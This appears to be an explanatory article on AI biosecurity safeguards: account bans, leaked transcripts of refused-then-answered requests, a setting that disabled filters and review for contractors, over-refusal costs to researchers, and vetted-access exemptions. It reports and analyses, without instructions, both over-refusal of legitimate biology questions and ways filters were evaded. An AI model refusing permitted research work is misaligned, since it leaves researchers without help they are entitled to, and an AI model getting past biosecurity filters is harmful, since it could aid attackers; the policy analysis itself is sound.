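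A blocked request can lead investigators to other people. The blocked chikungunya application led Anthropic to the platform behind it. The company banned the associated accounts in May 2026 and shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days, which suggests that companies need to frequently repeat bans on determined users.

A company that relies on long conversations being easier to detect also has to record them and keep examining them. According to The Next Web, the setting that turned off Anthropic's filters for contractors for eleven months also kept their conversations out of the company's review systems. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was putting less emphasis on checking conversations after the fact because this had not produced enough useful information.

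### Reach and depth

A leaked transcript can help more people than a live model, though it may help each of them less. In the ten-step example, people with both the 90%-accurate transcript and a live model gain about four times as much as people with only the transcript. The transcript therefore does as much harm as the live model if about four times as many capable and willing people use it.

| Accuracy of the transcript at each step | Uplift from transcript alone | Uplift from transcript and live model | Transcript users who do as much harm as one person with both |
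|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 points | 47 points | 4.1 |
| 95% | 31 points | 54 points | 1.8 |
| 98% | 47 points | 58 points | 1.2 |

The number of downloads is a poor guide to how many people will seriously try to use a transcript. If 100,000 people download the 90%-accurate transcript and one in 10,000 seriously tries to use it, there will be ten attempts. On average, the transcript will add about 1.2 successes across those attempts, as many as if two or three people had used it with help from a live model.

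A leaked transcript can eventually lead to as many successes as a live model because it stays available. Suppose five people use a live model before the company closes a gap in its refusals, and two people a year use the leaked transcript after that. The live model adds about 2.4 successes on average, and the transcript takes just over ten years to add the same number. But within that time, open-weight models may be able to write better instructions than the transcript contains. The transcript would then add little to what its readers could get elsewhere, so its permanence may matter less than it seems.

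The calculation also assumes that every success is equally harmful. If continued assistance lets people complete harder projects that kill ten times as many people, it would take about 41 transcript users, rather than 4, to do as much harm as one person with a live model. But a transcript can reach people who would never put their questions to a company that might report them.

### The cost to legitimate researchers

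Refusals also block people trying to cure diseases or prevent outbreaks. Anthropic points out that information useful for making a biological weapon can also help in developing a vaccine. Even an accurate filter will mostly stop harmless questions if very few users intend harm. Suppose a model receives a million biology questions and 100 of them come from would-be attackers. A filter that blocks 95% of the attackers' questions and 1% of everyone else's will stop 95 harmful questions and about 10,000 harmless ones.

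Companies disagree about how much over-refusal to accept, and sometimes change their minds. Sanderford told The New York Times that Anthropic accepted "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution". The company has since loosened the biology filter on its Fable 5 model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI executives told staff that models should not refuse too often, because refusals could obstruct health researchers.

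How many doubtful questions a company has to refuse depends partly on what it is trying to prevent. If it mainly fears sustained help, it can answer some of them and step in when a suspicious pattern develops. If it fears leaks just as much, it has to refuse more of them at the start, because even one answer can be leaked.

Giving trusted researchers fuller access can also reduce how much refusals hinder legitimate work. Esvelt thinks companies should restrict a wider range of biological information and share it only with approved users. Anthropic announced plans for such a system in October 2024. By February 2026, it had agreed to exempt from its filters up to 10,000 users at one large life sciences company, a few hundred people elsewhere, and government users with security clearance. OpenAI has also offered a life-sciences model to vetted partners, according to *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*.

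Researchers at large institutions will probably get approval more easily than people who work alone or in countries the companies do not serve. Every exempt user could also save an unfiltered answer and pass it on. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions at large organisations to the individual employees who need them instead of to everyone who works there.
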